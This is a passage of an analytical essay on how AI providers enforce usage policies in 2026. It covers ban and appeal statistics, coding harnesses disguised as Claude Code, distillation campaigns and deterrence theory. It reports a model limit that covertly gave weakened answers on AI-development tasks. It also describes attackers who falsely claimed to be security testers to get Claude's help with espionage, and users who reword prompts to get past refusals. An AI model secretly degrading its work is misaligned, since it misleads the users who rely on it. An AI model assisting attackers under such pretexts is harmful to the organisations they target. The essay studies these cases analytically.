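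However, OpenAI has acknowledged suspending some users by mistake. On June 5, 2026, it restored their access and emailed them about their accounts, according to a status notice copied in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). The incident lasted less than three hours by Pulsetic's timing. The notice doesn't give the number of users or the cause, but it confirms that users can lose their accounts through no fault of their own.

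An appeal is a better remedy for these mistakes than for selective enforcement. Both companies invite appeals from people who think the decision was wrong, but the hobbyist did jailbreak the model. Even if he showed that thousands of others had done the same and kept their accounts, the finding against him would still be correct. A reviewer might grant his appeal out of sympathy, but that decision would also be discretionary.

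### What the published counts show

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many of those appeals succeed. The earliest figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and the later ones from successive versions of its transparency page.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
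| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need more than 650 people reading cases for eight hours every day. Software therefore probably makes most of these decisions, or at least prepares them for staff to approve in bulk.

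Many of the bans may have little to do with what users asked Claude. Anthropic also bans accounts for being created from unsupported locations or for violating its terms in other ways, and its policy forbids automated account creation. Fake accounts could make up a large part of the total. The base-rate problem is milder for them because, when a large share of new sign-ups is fake, even a moderately accurate detector will usually be right about the accounts it flags. But Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so outsiders cannot tell how many bans fell on fraudsters, on people who used unauthorized third-party tools, or on researchers who tested a safeguard.

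The number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of error. Users appealed only about 3.5% of the account bans in the latest period. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes. If people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, it made about 1.2 million. The lower figure seems closer to the truth if most of the accounts were fake, since people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. Both figures assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly.

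The success rate of appeals more than tripled. The much larger number of bans may have included more innocent people, reviewers may have become more generous, or more users with good cases may have learned how to appeal. Anthropic does not publish how long appeals take, but it warns on its help page that responses are slower than normal, so some appeals from the period may still have been undecided when it counted them.

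OpenAI's figures show less about ordinary enforcement. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports 126,597 child-safety reports to the US clearinghouse for such cases and 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but no worldwide total of bans or appeals. The company publishes separate spreadsheets on its moderation in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these spreadsheets count warnings as suspensions, and that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions. The number of suspensions is therefore higher than the number of people locked out, perhaps by a lot.

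Neither company's headline figures show how many flags its staff reviewed or how many confirmed violations they let pass. The figures also leave out throttling, which may affect many more people than bans do.

OpenAI will soon have to disclose more in Europe. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first time it had put a chatbot under the law's strictest rules (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). By January 2027, the company must comply with duties that include independent audits, yearly assessments of risks such as harm to fundamental rights, and data access for vetted researchers (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). Researchers could then ask for enforcement records. They are less certain to get records about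 private conversations, because the decision treats ChatGPT as a search engine and the law protects confidentiality and trade secrets.

### Restrictions that users cannot see

A user can contest a ban or a warning because they know about it. In June 2026, Anthropic briefly adopted a restriction designed to be invisible. It had just released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, and its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. In the model's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, Anthropic revealed that Fable 5 would also give deliberately weakened help with some frontier AI development. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the passage, which covered work such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips.

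Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity and biology switched the user to a weaker model and displayed a notice. Under the limits on AI development, the user would stay on Fable 5 and get a worse answer without being told. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic argued that enforcing the rule through safeguards would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This explains why it wanted more than a written ban, but a visible safeguard would also slow these people down. Keeping the safeguard secret adds protection only if a notice would help them. A notice would help a determined competitor, who would then know when to reword a request or switch to a rival's model.

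The harm falls on people whom the classifier flags by mistake. They might spend days looking for an error in their own code, or decide that the model is bad at the task, and they would have no reason to appeal. The affected share of traffic is small, but if forbidden requests are rarer still, most of the 3 in 10,000 could be legitimate.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". The policy analyst Dean Ball called the limits "secret sabotage" and said they strengthened the argument that AI labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

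Anthropic apologized the day after the release and made the restriction visible. Flagged requests would now switch openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. It kept the restriction, so it did not satisfy critics such as Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, who objected to Anthropic using its best model for frontier research while stopping others from doing so.

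The episode suggests that a hidden restriction is hard to defend once people learn of it, even if it affects few people. But they learned of this one only because Anthropic disclosed it in the system card. The company's promise that users "will see this every time it happens" applied to Fable 5's limits on AI development. Anthropic's usage policy still lists throttling and limiting access as alternatives to a warning, without promising to tell the user about either.

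## What happens when a tolerated practice is suddenly punished

When thousands of people openly break a rule for months without consequence, they may come to rely on the provider's inaction. Disputes over such practices tend to follow the same sequence. The terms at least arguably forbid a practice, but people do it openly and others build products on it. As the practice grows, it costs the provider more. Eventually the provider blocks it or starts banning people, users protest, and the provider then clarifies its terms or narrows the penalty. Four disputes in 2026 followed this sequence to different degrees, though one turned out to involve no violation.

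### Coding tools on flat-rate subscriptions

Anthropic sells Claude to programmers either for a flat monthly fee that covers its own coding program, Claude Code, or through an API that charges for use. Some subscribers preferred rival programs such as OpenCode, which the technology news site VentureBeat calls harnesses. A harness connects to the subscriber's account and has Claude work through tasks automatically. OpenCode connected by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

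In January 2026, Anthropic blocked programs that disguised themselves this way, and some subscribers lost their accounts. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, said the programs broke the terms of service. They also produced unusual traffic without the usage data Claude Code sends back, which made it harder to fix bugs, set rate limits and help customers. He told developers to use the API. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew of, but some customers were canceling anyway. OpenCode quickly released a version that ran on ChatGPT subscriptions.

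Anthropic worded its rule most clearly after it had already blocked outside tools. In February, its new consumer terms limited subscription logins to Claude Code and the Claude website, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a history of the dispute. In May, the company let subscribers use outside tools again, but only by drawing on a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

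The usage policy that took effect in November forbids providing access to Claude through unauthorized services, including those that "route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent the product or client being used". Anthropic seems to have aimed this rule mainly at people who run such services rather than at subscribers who install them. Because the rule covers only unauthorized services, it can also permit the tools that the May credit covers.

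This dispute fits the sequence well, though it is unclear whether Anthropic tolerated the harnesses before blocking them. Programmers used them openly, but the harnesses hid their identity from Anthropic's servers. The company may have known and allowed it, which would be tolerance, or it may have needed until January to build a block that worked. Shihipar's explanation is consistent with both.

### The locked Google account

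Google had a similar dispute a month later, in February 2026, when it restricted subscribers to its expensive Ultra plan without warning because they had connected through OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, according to the same history. But Google rewrote the terms of its coding tool, Antigravity, only in December, after an incident unrelated to outside tools.

*Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026), a day-by-day account, reports that on November 28 a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his whole account, including his Gmail address. Google's message suggested that someone, possibly a bot, had used several accounts, including his, to break its policies. Other developers feared that they too could lose their accounts by using Antigravity. One of them, Morgan Linton, pointed out that a ban from Claude or Grok takes away a coding tool,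 but not "your personal email that your whole life is connected to".

Google restored the account the next day. An automated fraud check had flagged it because Noah activated a gifted trial after leaving the account unused for a while. Google called the suspension a false positive, unrelated to Antigravity. The incident therefore involved no tolerated practice and no crackdown, but protest and clearer terms still followed.

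According to *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026), the old terms warned that violations could lead to suspension of a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts". Gemini CLI is another of Google's coding tools. Read literally, the warning didn't cover users' email, but people log in to Antigravity with their Google account, so their worry was understandable. The new terms limit the penalty to Antigravity, offer an appeal and promise "no impact on your broader Google account".

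Google also said that developers may run the unmodified Antigravity program from inside another coding program. They still may not pool accounts or use software that reaches the model directly with an Antigravity login. Anthropic set a similar rule in February. Under both policies, customers reach the model through the company's own program, which can presumably keep reporting usage data.

In response to the protest, Google said its standard approach to violations is to warn the user first and then disable only the service concerned. If the account of February's restrictions is right, Google either did not follow this approach then or adopted it later.

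### A new rule with a month's notice

OpenAI took the opposite side in the dispute over coding tools. Around February 2026, it partnered with OpenCode and two similar projects so that their users could connect ChatGPT subscriptions. But since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models.

OpenAI's approval requirement mainly affects model routers, which send each request to one of several models, and AI gateways, which give a customer's software a single connection to many models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An approved service must meet OpenAI's standards for safeguards, investigate suspected misuse and enforce the rules consistently. A travel app that uses a model to suggest hotels does not need approval, because its customers get the app's features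 rather than direct access to the model.

This case does not fit the sequence well. OpenAI describes the approval requirement as part of an update, so the routers had apparently not been breaking its usage policy before. OpenAI also gave 30 days' notice when it published the rule on October 21, though it does not state how long a review takes.

The prior-approval rule partly reverses an earlier choice. Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications. It then dropped registration and relied on monitoring for violations. Monitoring is less work for honest developers, but it is less effective when a router stands between OpenAI and the user. OpenAI may see that one of the router's customers is misusing the model but not know which one. Prior approval makes the router responsible for identifying that customer.

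### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic forbids training a model on Claude's outputs without its authorization, and OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs to train substitutes for them.

For more than a year, these bans did little to stop the largest violators. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI traced distillation by Chinese companies to late 2024 or earlier. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). On February 12, 2026, OpenAI complained to a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Its memo mentioned accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, The News reported. Google and xAI made similar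 accusations against Chinese companies, according to Mahmood, who testified before the same committee in April.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days after OpenAI's memo. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
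|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |

Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services, which resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. The violators were hiding and Anthropic was banning the accounts it found, so it seems wrong to say the company tolerated them. The prohibition went largely unenforced because it was hard to enforce.

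The campaigns then grew, or Anthropic became better at finding them. In September, it accused seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. At their peak, these operators made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Each account therefore averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day, whereas the accounts in the February announcement had averaged about 670 in total. Such heavy use should be easier to notice, but a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight may also produce hundreds of exchanges, so Anthropic cannot identify these operators by volume alone.

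In October, Anthropic reported that new defenses had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes the evidence as early, and a 90 percent cut would leave distillers with ten times as much data as a 99 percent cut. Even so, enforcement seems to have improved a great deal within a year.

Some of the people affected were customers of the accused companies. Several of these companies sent customers' requests to Claude without telling them, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). A customer of a proxy service may likewise lose access because of what the service did with other accounts.

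The new terms are also stricter, whereas the sequence usually ends with some relief for users. OpenAI's November policy covers people who write training tasks, score answers or select data for a rival model, even if they never train it themselves. A freelancer who has ChatGPT grade another company's training examples could break this rule without knowing what distillation is.

The security agencies also advised American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is worth less. This resembles the hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic made visible in June after a day of protest, and it carries the same risk for customers who are wrongly suspected.

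### When crackdowns work

In Lando and Shavell's tax example, auditing half the population heavily deterred more cheating than auditing everyone lightly. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, applied the same idea to police work. They define a crackdown as both arbitrary and publicized. The police watch one group more closely than another that is about equally likely to offend, and they publicize this so that people in the group know about it before they decide what to do.

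In one example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain to be caught, so 50 people offend. If they announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, all the brown-eyed citizens obey the law and only the 25 blue-eyed citizens inclined to crime offend.

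The general model lets people gain different amounts from an offense. Someone who gains *x* offends if *x > pT*, where *p* is the probability of being caught and *T* is the penalty. If *F(z)* is the share of people who gain no more than *z*, the share who offend is *1 − F(pT)*. Suppose the police have enough staff to catch offenders with an average probability of *P*. They can apply *P* to everyone, or watch a share *m* of people at a higher probability *h* and the rest at a lower probability *l*, provided that

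*mh + (1 − m)l = P.*

The crackdown is better if

*m[1 − F(hT)] + (1 − m)[1 − F(lT)] < 1 − F(PT).*

This tends to hold when a little monitoring deters almost nobody and a lot deters many, as in the example. If the first checks deter most people and each further check deters fewer, the police should monitor everyone equally. Eeckhout and colleagues also proved that the best plan never needs more than two levels of monitoring.

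They tested the theory on speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to 2003. The police announced the section of highway and the six-hour period they would monitor, but hid the radar so that drivers could not slow down only beside it. The police were limited mainly by the number of tickets they could process, since the radar cost little to run.

An announced crackdown also leaves fewer cases to process. In the example with 100 citizens, random checks catch 25 offenders, each of whom must be processed. The announced crackdown catches nobody, because everyone the police check has complied. AI providers face a similar constraint, since software can flag accounts cheaply but reviewers are expensive. A provider could announce that in March it will review every flagged account that uses a particular tool, and might then find few violations.

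None of the 2026 episodes meets all the conditions. The last column of the table covers the condition that people must find it hard to leave the targeted group, which is also a condition in Lando and Shavell's theory.

| Episode | Announced in advance? | Arbitrary choice of group? | Hard to escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's block on harnesses | No | No, the harnesses disguised themselves | Partly, if the block catches new disguises |
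| Google's February restrictions | No | Unclear, if similar tools stayed connected | No, if users could change tools |
| OpenAI's approval rule | Yes, by 30 days | No, it depends on what the service does | Unclear |
| Action against distillers | Only in part, through reports on earlier cases | No, the distillers did more harm | No, they opened new accounts |

The missing announcements matter most where the provider banned people. A ban without warning comes too late to deter the person banned, though it may deter others who hear about it. A technical block, by contrast, stops a harness from connecting whether or not its users knew about it beforehand, so the theory of crackdowns gives little reason to object to Anthropic's block. The account bans that came with it are harder to defend, and Anthropic reversed them within days.

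Some criminologists have another explanation for crackdowns, which is that a burst of visible enforcement may work as a bluff, leading people to overestimate the risk for some time afterwards. Eeckhout and colleagues reject this as a basis for their model because it requires people to be systematically wrong. Lawrence Sherman, for example, recommended highly visible crackdowns followed by secret reductions in policing, but warned that the bluff would stop working if overused. Noah's suspension accidentally worked like such a bluff, because developers who had broken no rule became afraid to use Antigravity. Google hurried to correct their misunderstanding, which makes sense because they are its customers.

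Google gave up some deterrence when it narrowed the penalty. Suppose a developer values a forbidden shortcut at $50, access to Antigravity at $500 and his whole Google account at $10,000. If he thinks he could lose the whole account for a violation, a 0.5% risk of being caught is enough to deter him. If he can lose only Antigravity, the risk has to reach 10%. But an innocent developer banned by mistake now loses something he values at $500 instead of $10,000, and automated checks had just gone wrong. The trade seems good for a company that can detect violations fairly reliably.

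### Load, fraud and fair pricing against lost reliance

Heavy use through harnesses can make a flat price unworkable. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $200 a month. Ninety of them cost the provider $100 each in computing, and the other ten run agents day and night and cost $1,500 each. The provider takes in $20,000 and spends $24,000. It can raise the price for everyone, which makes light users pay for heavy ones, or it can make heavy users pay for more of what they use.

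But this is a reason to limit how much customers use, whichever program they prefer. It doesn't explain why someone who sends a few requests a day through OpenCode should lose access. Anthropic's separate credit in May came closer to solving the pricing problem, and the company could perhaps have introduced it in January. OpenAI was willing to accept the same tools, which suggests that the load was bearable, although it may have been taking a loss to win programmers from a rival.

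Shihipar's complaint about missing usage data is stronger on this point, because it applies to light users too. It is also relevant to detecting fraud. The security agencies found that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, and they advised providers to compare each subscription with the amount of use it produces. Software that disguises itself makes that comparison less reliable. If many honest customers use disguised software, the provider cannot treat a disguise as a sign of fraud.

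The losses fell mainly on people who had planned around the old arrangement. A programmer mid-project had to switch tools or pay API prices, and may have already paid for the month. The makers of harnesses lost the feature that attracted many of their users, but they had less reason to be surprised because they knew their software was posing as Claude Code, which many subscribers probably didn't know. Whatever legal rights past tolerance gives subscribers, a month's notice would have spared them most of the disruption.

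Advance notice also has drawbacks. The extra load continues until the deadline, and heavy users may rush to get as much as they can before then. A provider can limit both problems by capping use through outside tools until the block takes effect. Notice is most dangerous with distillers and resellers, who would spend the month preparing new accounts. Even with them, a provider could follow the Belgian police and announce the rule and the date while keeping its detection methods secret.

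## How users behave when the rule is unclear

Providers usually don't warn users before acting, so users have to decide how far to go without knowing what the provider will tolerate.

### A model of the decision

Craswell and Calfee analyzed the same problem in law in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), where a business may have to take "reasonable" care without knowing what a court will consider reasonable. They had already worked through the mathematics in a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985).

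Let *x* measure how far someone goes, for example the number of tests a researcher runs on a chatbot's safeguards. The provider has a limit, but she learns where it is only after she has chosen *x*. *B(x)* is her benefit, *F(x)* is the chance that the limit turns out to be lower than *x*, so that the provider punishes her, and *S* is the size of the punishment. She picks the *x* that maximizes

*B(x) − F(x)·S.*

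The working paper mostly deals with damages that grow with the harm, but it also covers a fixed penalty, which is closer to losing an account. Under a fixed penalty, another test is worth running as long as it adds more benefit than expected punishment. If there is a stopping point between none and all of the tests, it lies where

*B′(x) = F′(x)·S.*

Uncertainty affects her in two opposing ways. She might get away with a violation, so the average penalty is less than *S*, which makes her bolder. But each test she gives up lowers her chance of punishment, which gives her a reason to stay well inside the limit. Calfee and Craswell noted that earlier models of deterrence typically left out the second effect, because in them the chance of punishment depended on the amount of policing and not on how badly a person behaved.

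The balance depends partly on how widely the possible limits vary. In the invented example below, the researcher can run up to 90 tests worth $30 each, and she loses an account worth $2,000 if she exceeds the limit. In every row, the limit averages 50 tests and all values in the range are equally likely.

| What she knows about the limit | Tests she runs | Chance of a ban | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
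| It is exactly 50 | 50 | 0% | $1,500 |
| It is between 30 and 70 | 30 | 0% | $900 |
| It is between 0 and 100 | 90 | 90% | $900 |

In the middle row, where the rule is somewhat unclear, each test after the thirtieth raises the risk of a ban by 2.5 percentage points, which costs her $50 on average, so she becomes overcautious and stops at 30. In the last row, where the rule is very unclear, each test adds only one point of risk, or $20, so she becomes reckless and runs them all.

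Her recklessness depends on whether she can finish all 90 tests before the provider reacts. If the provider closed her account as soon as she crossed the limit, she would lose the remaining tests too, and she would do best to stop after about 33. Fast enforcement therefore makes overcaution more likely, at least among people with valuable accounts.

She would also prefer a known limit of 31 tests, worth $930, to an unknown one that averages 50. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, the legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov observed a similar preference among large corporations, which will accept less favorable rules as long as the rules are clear. In a 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they explained that legal uncertainty harms firms when bigger departures from the rule are more likely to provoke enforcement. AI providers fit this condition fairly well, since they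 act more readily against repeated or serious violations.

### Deterring the wrong person

Users often have to decide only whether to run a test. As in the theory of crackdowns, a person who cares only about average gains and losses will then run it if the gain exceeds the penalty times the chance of a ban.

Suppose users have a 5% chance of losing their account if they do something the rule might forbid. A researcher whose account is worth $2,000 to her expects to lose $100, so she drops a test worth $50. A misuser with a $20 throwaway account expects to lose $1, and goes ahead for a gain of $10. The researcher gives up once the chance passes 2.5% and the misuser once it passes 50%, so any level of enforcement in between deters only the researcher.

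This result rests on several assumptions, most importantly that both people face the same risk. A provider that could tell them apart would ban the misuser more often than the researcher, but to deter only him it would have to make his risk more than 20 times hers. In the earlier example of 100 flagged accounts, the imperfect check caught eight of ten fraudsters and one of five researchers, so a flagged fraudster's risk was only four times a flagged researcher's. With that check, the provider could not deter the misuser without also deterring the researcher, however many accounts it examined.

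The example also assumes that each of them would lose only the account if banned. A misuser who fears prosecution has more to lose, and a 1% chance of a $10,000 legal bill would be enough to stop him. A researcher may have a reputation to protect. If she also gives a large loss more weight than its expected value, as most people probably do, she will give up at an even lower risk.

Some misusers stand to lose less than the $20. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI service, and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Closing the account tied to that key would have stopped the attacks, but the loss would have fallen on its owner. A fraudster who has built his business around one long-standing account, however, may value it as much as the researcher values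 hers.

A traditional answer to weak deterrence is to raise the penalty in inverse proportion to the chance of being caught, so that if authorities catch one offender in 20, the penalty is 20 times the harm. Calfee and Craswell showed that this multiplier is too large when the penalty is based on the full harm and people can lower their risk of punishment by holding back. AI providers have a more basic problem, because they can't make a $20 account worth $400 to the person who loses it.

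This is a reason to doubt that a general risk of bans will discourage the people who do the most harm. Banning misusers can still be useful, since a ban interrupts the misuse even if it deters nobody. We can't tell from the example how many researchers hold back, and their own reports of fear are better evidence of that.

### Why people probe models

A user's response to the risk also depends on what they gain from breaking the rule. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each for further names. The interviewees included university researchers, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm.

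Most of them did it in their own time, and most did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many were also curious, and many worried about the harm models might do. One wanted the public to understand that the safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. Others did it for their jobs, hoped to be hired, or enjoyed the attention on social media.

None of the interviewees said they wanted to do harm, but the researchers recognized that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes, and they had recruited people who shared their results openly. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so they are better evidence of what attracts people to probing than of how people respond to enforcement today.

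The motives matter because some require publicity. A tester who wants to warn people about a weak safeguard has to publish, often under a name the provider can trace, while a fraudster has every reason to keep quiet. Open testers may therefore face a higher risk of punishment than fraudsters, which makes the problem in the example worse.

Probing is also common among ordinary users. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of the 351 whose chatbot had refused a task, 231 had tried to get the answer anyway. Their reasons were split about equally between entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information.

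Grosse and Ebert call pushing back against a refusal "jailbreaking", a broad use of the term that could include a user who reworded a harmless question after a mistaken refusal. One respondent wrote that the chatbot had misinterpreted the input and that "I was doing nothing wrong". A provider that punished everyone who pushed back would lose about a quarter of its regular users, if they resemble the people in this survey.

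Seeing the policy did not stop everyone from trying to get past a refusal. Of the 351 people, 199 recognized a refusal because the chatbot displayed its policy, and 231 tried to get past one. At least 79 must therefore have done both, though perhaps on different occasions. The survey had no question about whether they thought they were risking their accounts.

### What users know about the rules

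The model's *F(x)* is a person's belief about the risk, and people who have never heard of the anti-circumvention clause may believe there is no risk. Recent studies have examined what AI users know about related subjects. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organization, 41 of 65 respondents were unaware of any AI policy at work, and another 18 were unclear on its details. In *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), 54% of participants said that their organization had no policy on generative AI or that they knew of none, and 84% wrongly assumed that OpenAI's privacy policies promised secure communication channels.

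These figures concern employers' rules and privacy terms, not usage policies. Some respondents may have been unaware of an employer's policy because there wasn't one. Still, people this unsure about the rules at their own workplace probably know little about a chatbot provider's ban on circumvention. If so, the overcautious users will mostly be those who read terms carefully or have a lawyer who does, and they are more likely to be professional researchers than hobbyists.

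Users may first learn of a rule when a chatbot refuses a request. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of users' reactions to chatbots, users reacted worst to direct refusals, and their reactions to partial compliance were closest to those for full compliance. The chatbot's way of responding explained about 22% of the variation in users' ethical judgments, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites several studies in which users preferred refusals that gave reasons and alternatives. But these findings are about opinions, and a user who appreciates a courteous refusal may still reword the request and try again.

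### Whether explaining a penalty helps

The best evidence on what people do after a penalty comes from Reddit, where moderators remove posts that break a community's rules but do not always say why. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. Only 18% accepted that it was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason. Users who had received no notice made up their own theories of how moderation worked. Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

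Explanations also seem to change behavior. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analyzed 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, describes a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu of about 10,000 users in 40 communities. Users broke fewer rules after a removal, and the decrease was larger when they had received an explanation or guidelines. Moderators in these studies chose when to give explanations, so part of the effect could arise because they more often give them to users who seem willing to learn.

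A larger study suggests that explanations do not suit every violation. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. It classified users as withdrawing if they posted much less afterwards, resisting if they kept breaking the rules, and complying if they did neither. Elaborate explanations reduced resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. Messages from bots led to more compliance and less withdrawal than messages from moderators' personal or team accounts, though this comparison is a little uncertain because the researchers identified bots by their usernames.

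If the same holds for chatbots, a provider could send a hobbyist an automated warning that explains the rule. It should be more careful with someone who wants help with a weapon, partly because details of what triggered the warning could help that person avoid detection. But the comparison is limited, because someone who posts on Reddit needs the moderators to leave the post up to reach other people, while a jailbreaker needs only one answer, in private, and can keep trying.

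Because chatbot conversations are private, users also can't learn from seeing others warned. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) studied two large Reddit communities with 85.5 million posts between them. It compared users who had commented in a thread where a moderator explained a removal with similar users who had not. The bystanders later posted more, but their posts were not significantly better. Shan and Qiu, by contrast, found that users did learn from seeing other people's posts removed. A provider that wanted its users to learn this way would have to publish examples of its decisions.

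### Learning the real rule from other users

Without such examples, users ask each other. Inie and colleagues found that people who probe models share ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, mostly as scattered screenshots. Even some professional red-teamers built their collections of methods from Twitter. Only one interviewee mentioned any criticism for publicizing jailbreaks, and only on one occasion. A newcomer would see many people breaking the rule openly and hardly anyone objecting.

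Newcomers' impressions of enforcement depend on who chooses to post. Imagine that 1,000 people test a chatbot and the provider bans 50 of them, or 5%. On a support forum, 25 of the banned users complain and 19 other users say they were not banned. A reader who counted those posts would put the risk of a ban at 57%. On a forum for showing off jailbreaks, 190 people post their successes and only two report bans, so the same method would put the risk at 1%.

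The researcher in the earlier example would drop her test after reading the support forum and run it after reading the other one. She wouldn't learn from either forum why the provider banned those people, or whether the successful jailbreakers had permission.

### Moving to open-weight models

A user who finds the risk too high can switch to an open-weight model, such as Llama 4, and run it on their own computer. The model's usage policy still applies, but the user has no account to lose and usually nobody monitors what they do.

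The example suggests that researchers would be more likely than misusers to switch to an open-weight model. Suppose such a model suits both less well than a commercial chatbot, and is worth $30 to the researcher and $6 to the misuser. The researcher would switch, because the chatbot would leave her $50 worse off on average. The misuser would stay, because he still gains $9 from the chatbot after allowing for the risk. A misuser who needs long, uninterrupted use might well decide differently, since replacing even a cheap account is a nuisance.

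Evidence that enforcement pushes people elsewhere again comes mostly from social media. In their review of earlier research, Zhou and colleagues note that banning or restricting whole online communities often displaces harmful behavior instead of ending it. Moving to an open-weight model is harder in some ways than moving to another forum, because it requires suitable hardware and some technical skill. Safety researchers who move can still find weaknesses that many models share, but they cannot test whether a commercial provider's own filters work.

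### Posing as a legitimate tester

Misusers who stay on a commercial service can try to pass as users the provider would tolerate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case from September 2025. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese state-sponsored used Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses.

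The false claim worked on Claude for long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic detected the activity because it went on for so long, and banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. So the deception was aimed at the model's refusals, and the report does not mention any attempt to persuade Anthropic's staff. But a reviewer who read only one of those conversations would have seen the same claim, attached to tasks that looked legitimate.

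Such claims also hurt honest testers, because they make a true statement of purpose less informative. Suppose 100 accounts use a chatbot to probe computer networks, 90 belonging to legitimate testers and 10 to attackers. If all the testers explain their purpose and no attacker does, the provider can tell the two groups apart. If nine of the attackers give the same explanation, 90 of the 99 accounts that offer it belong to testers. That is 91%, barely above the 90% the provider could have assumed without any explanation.

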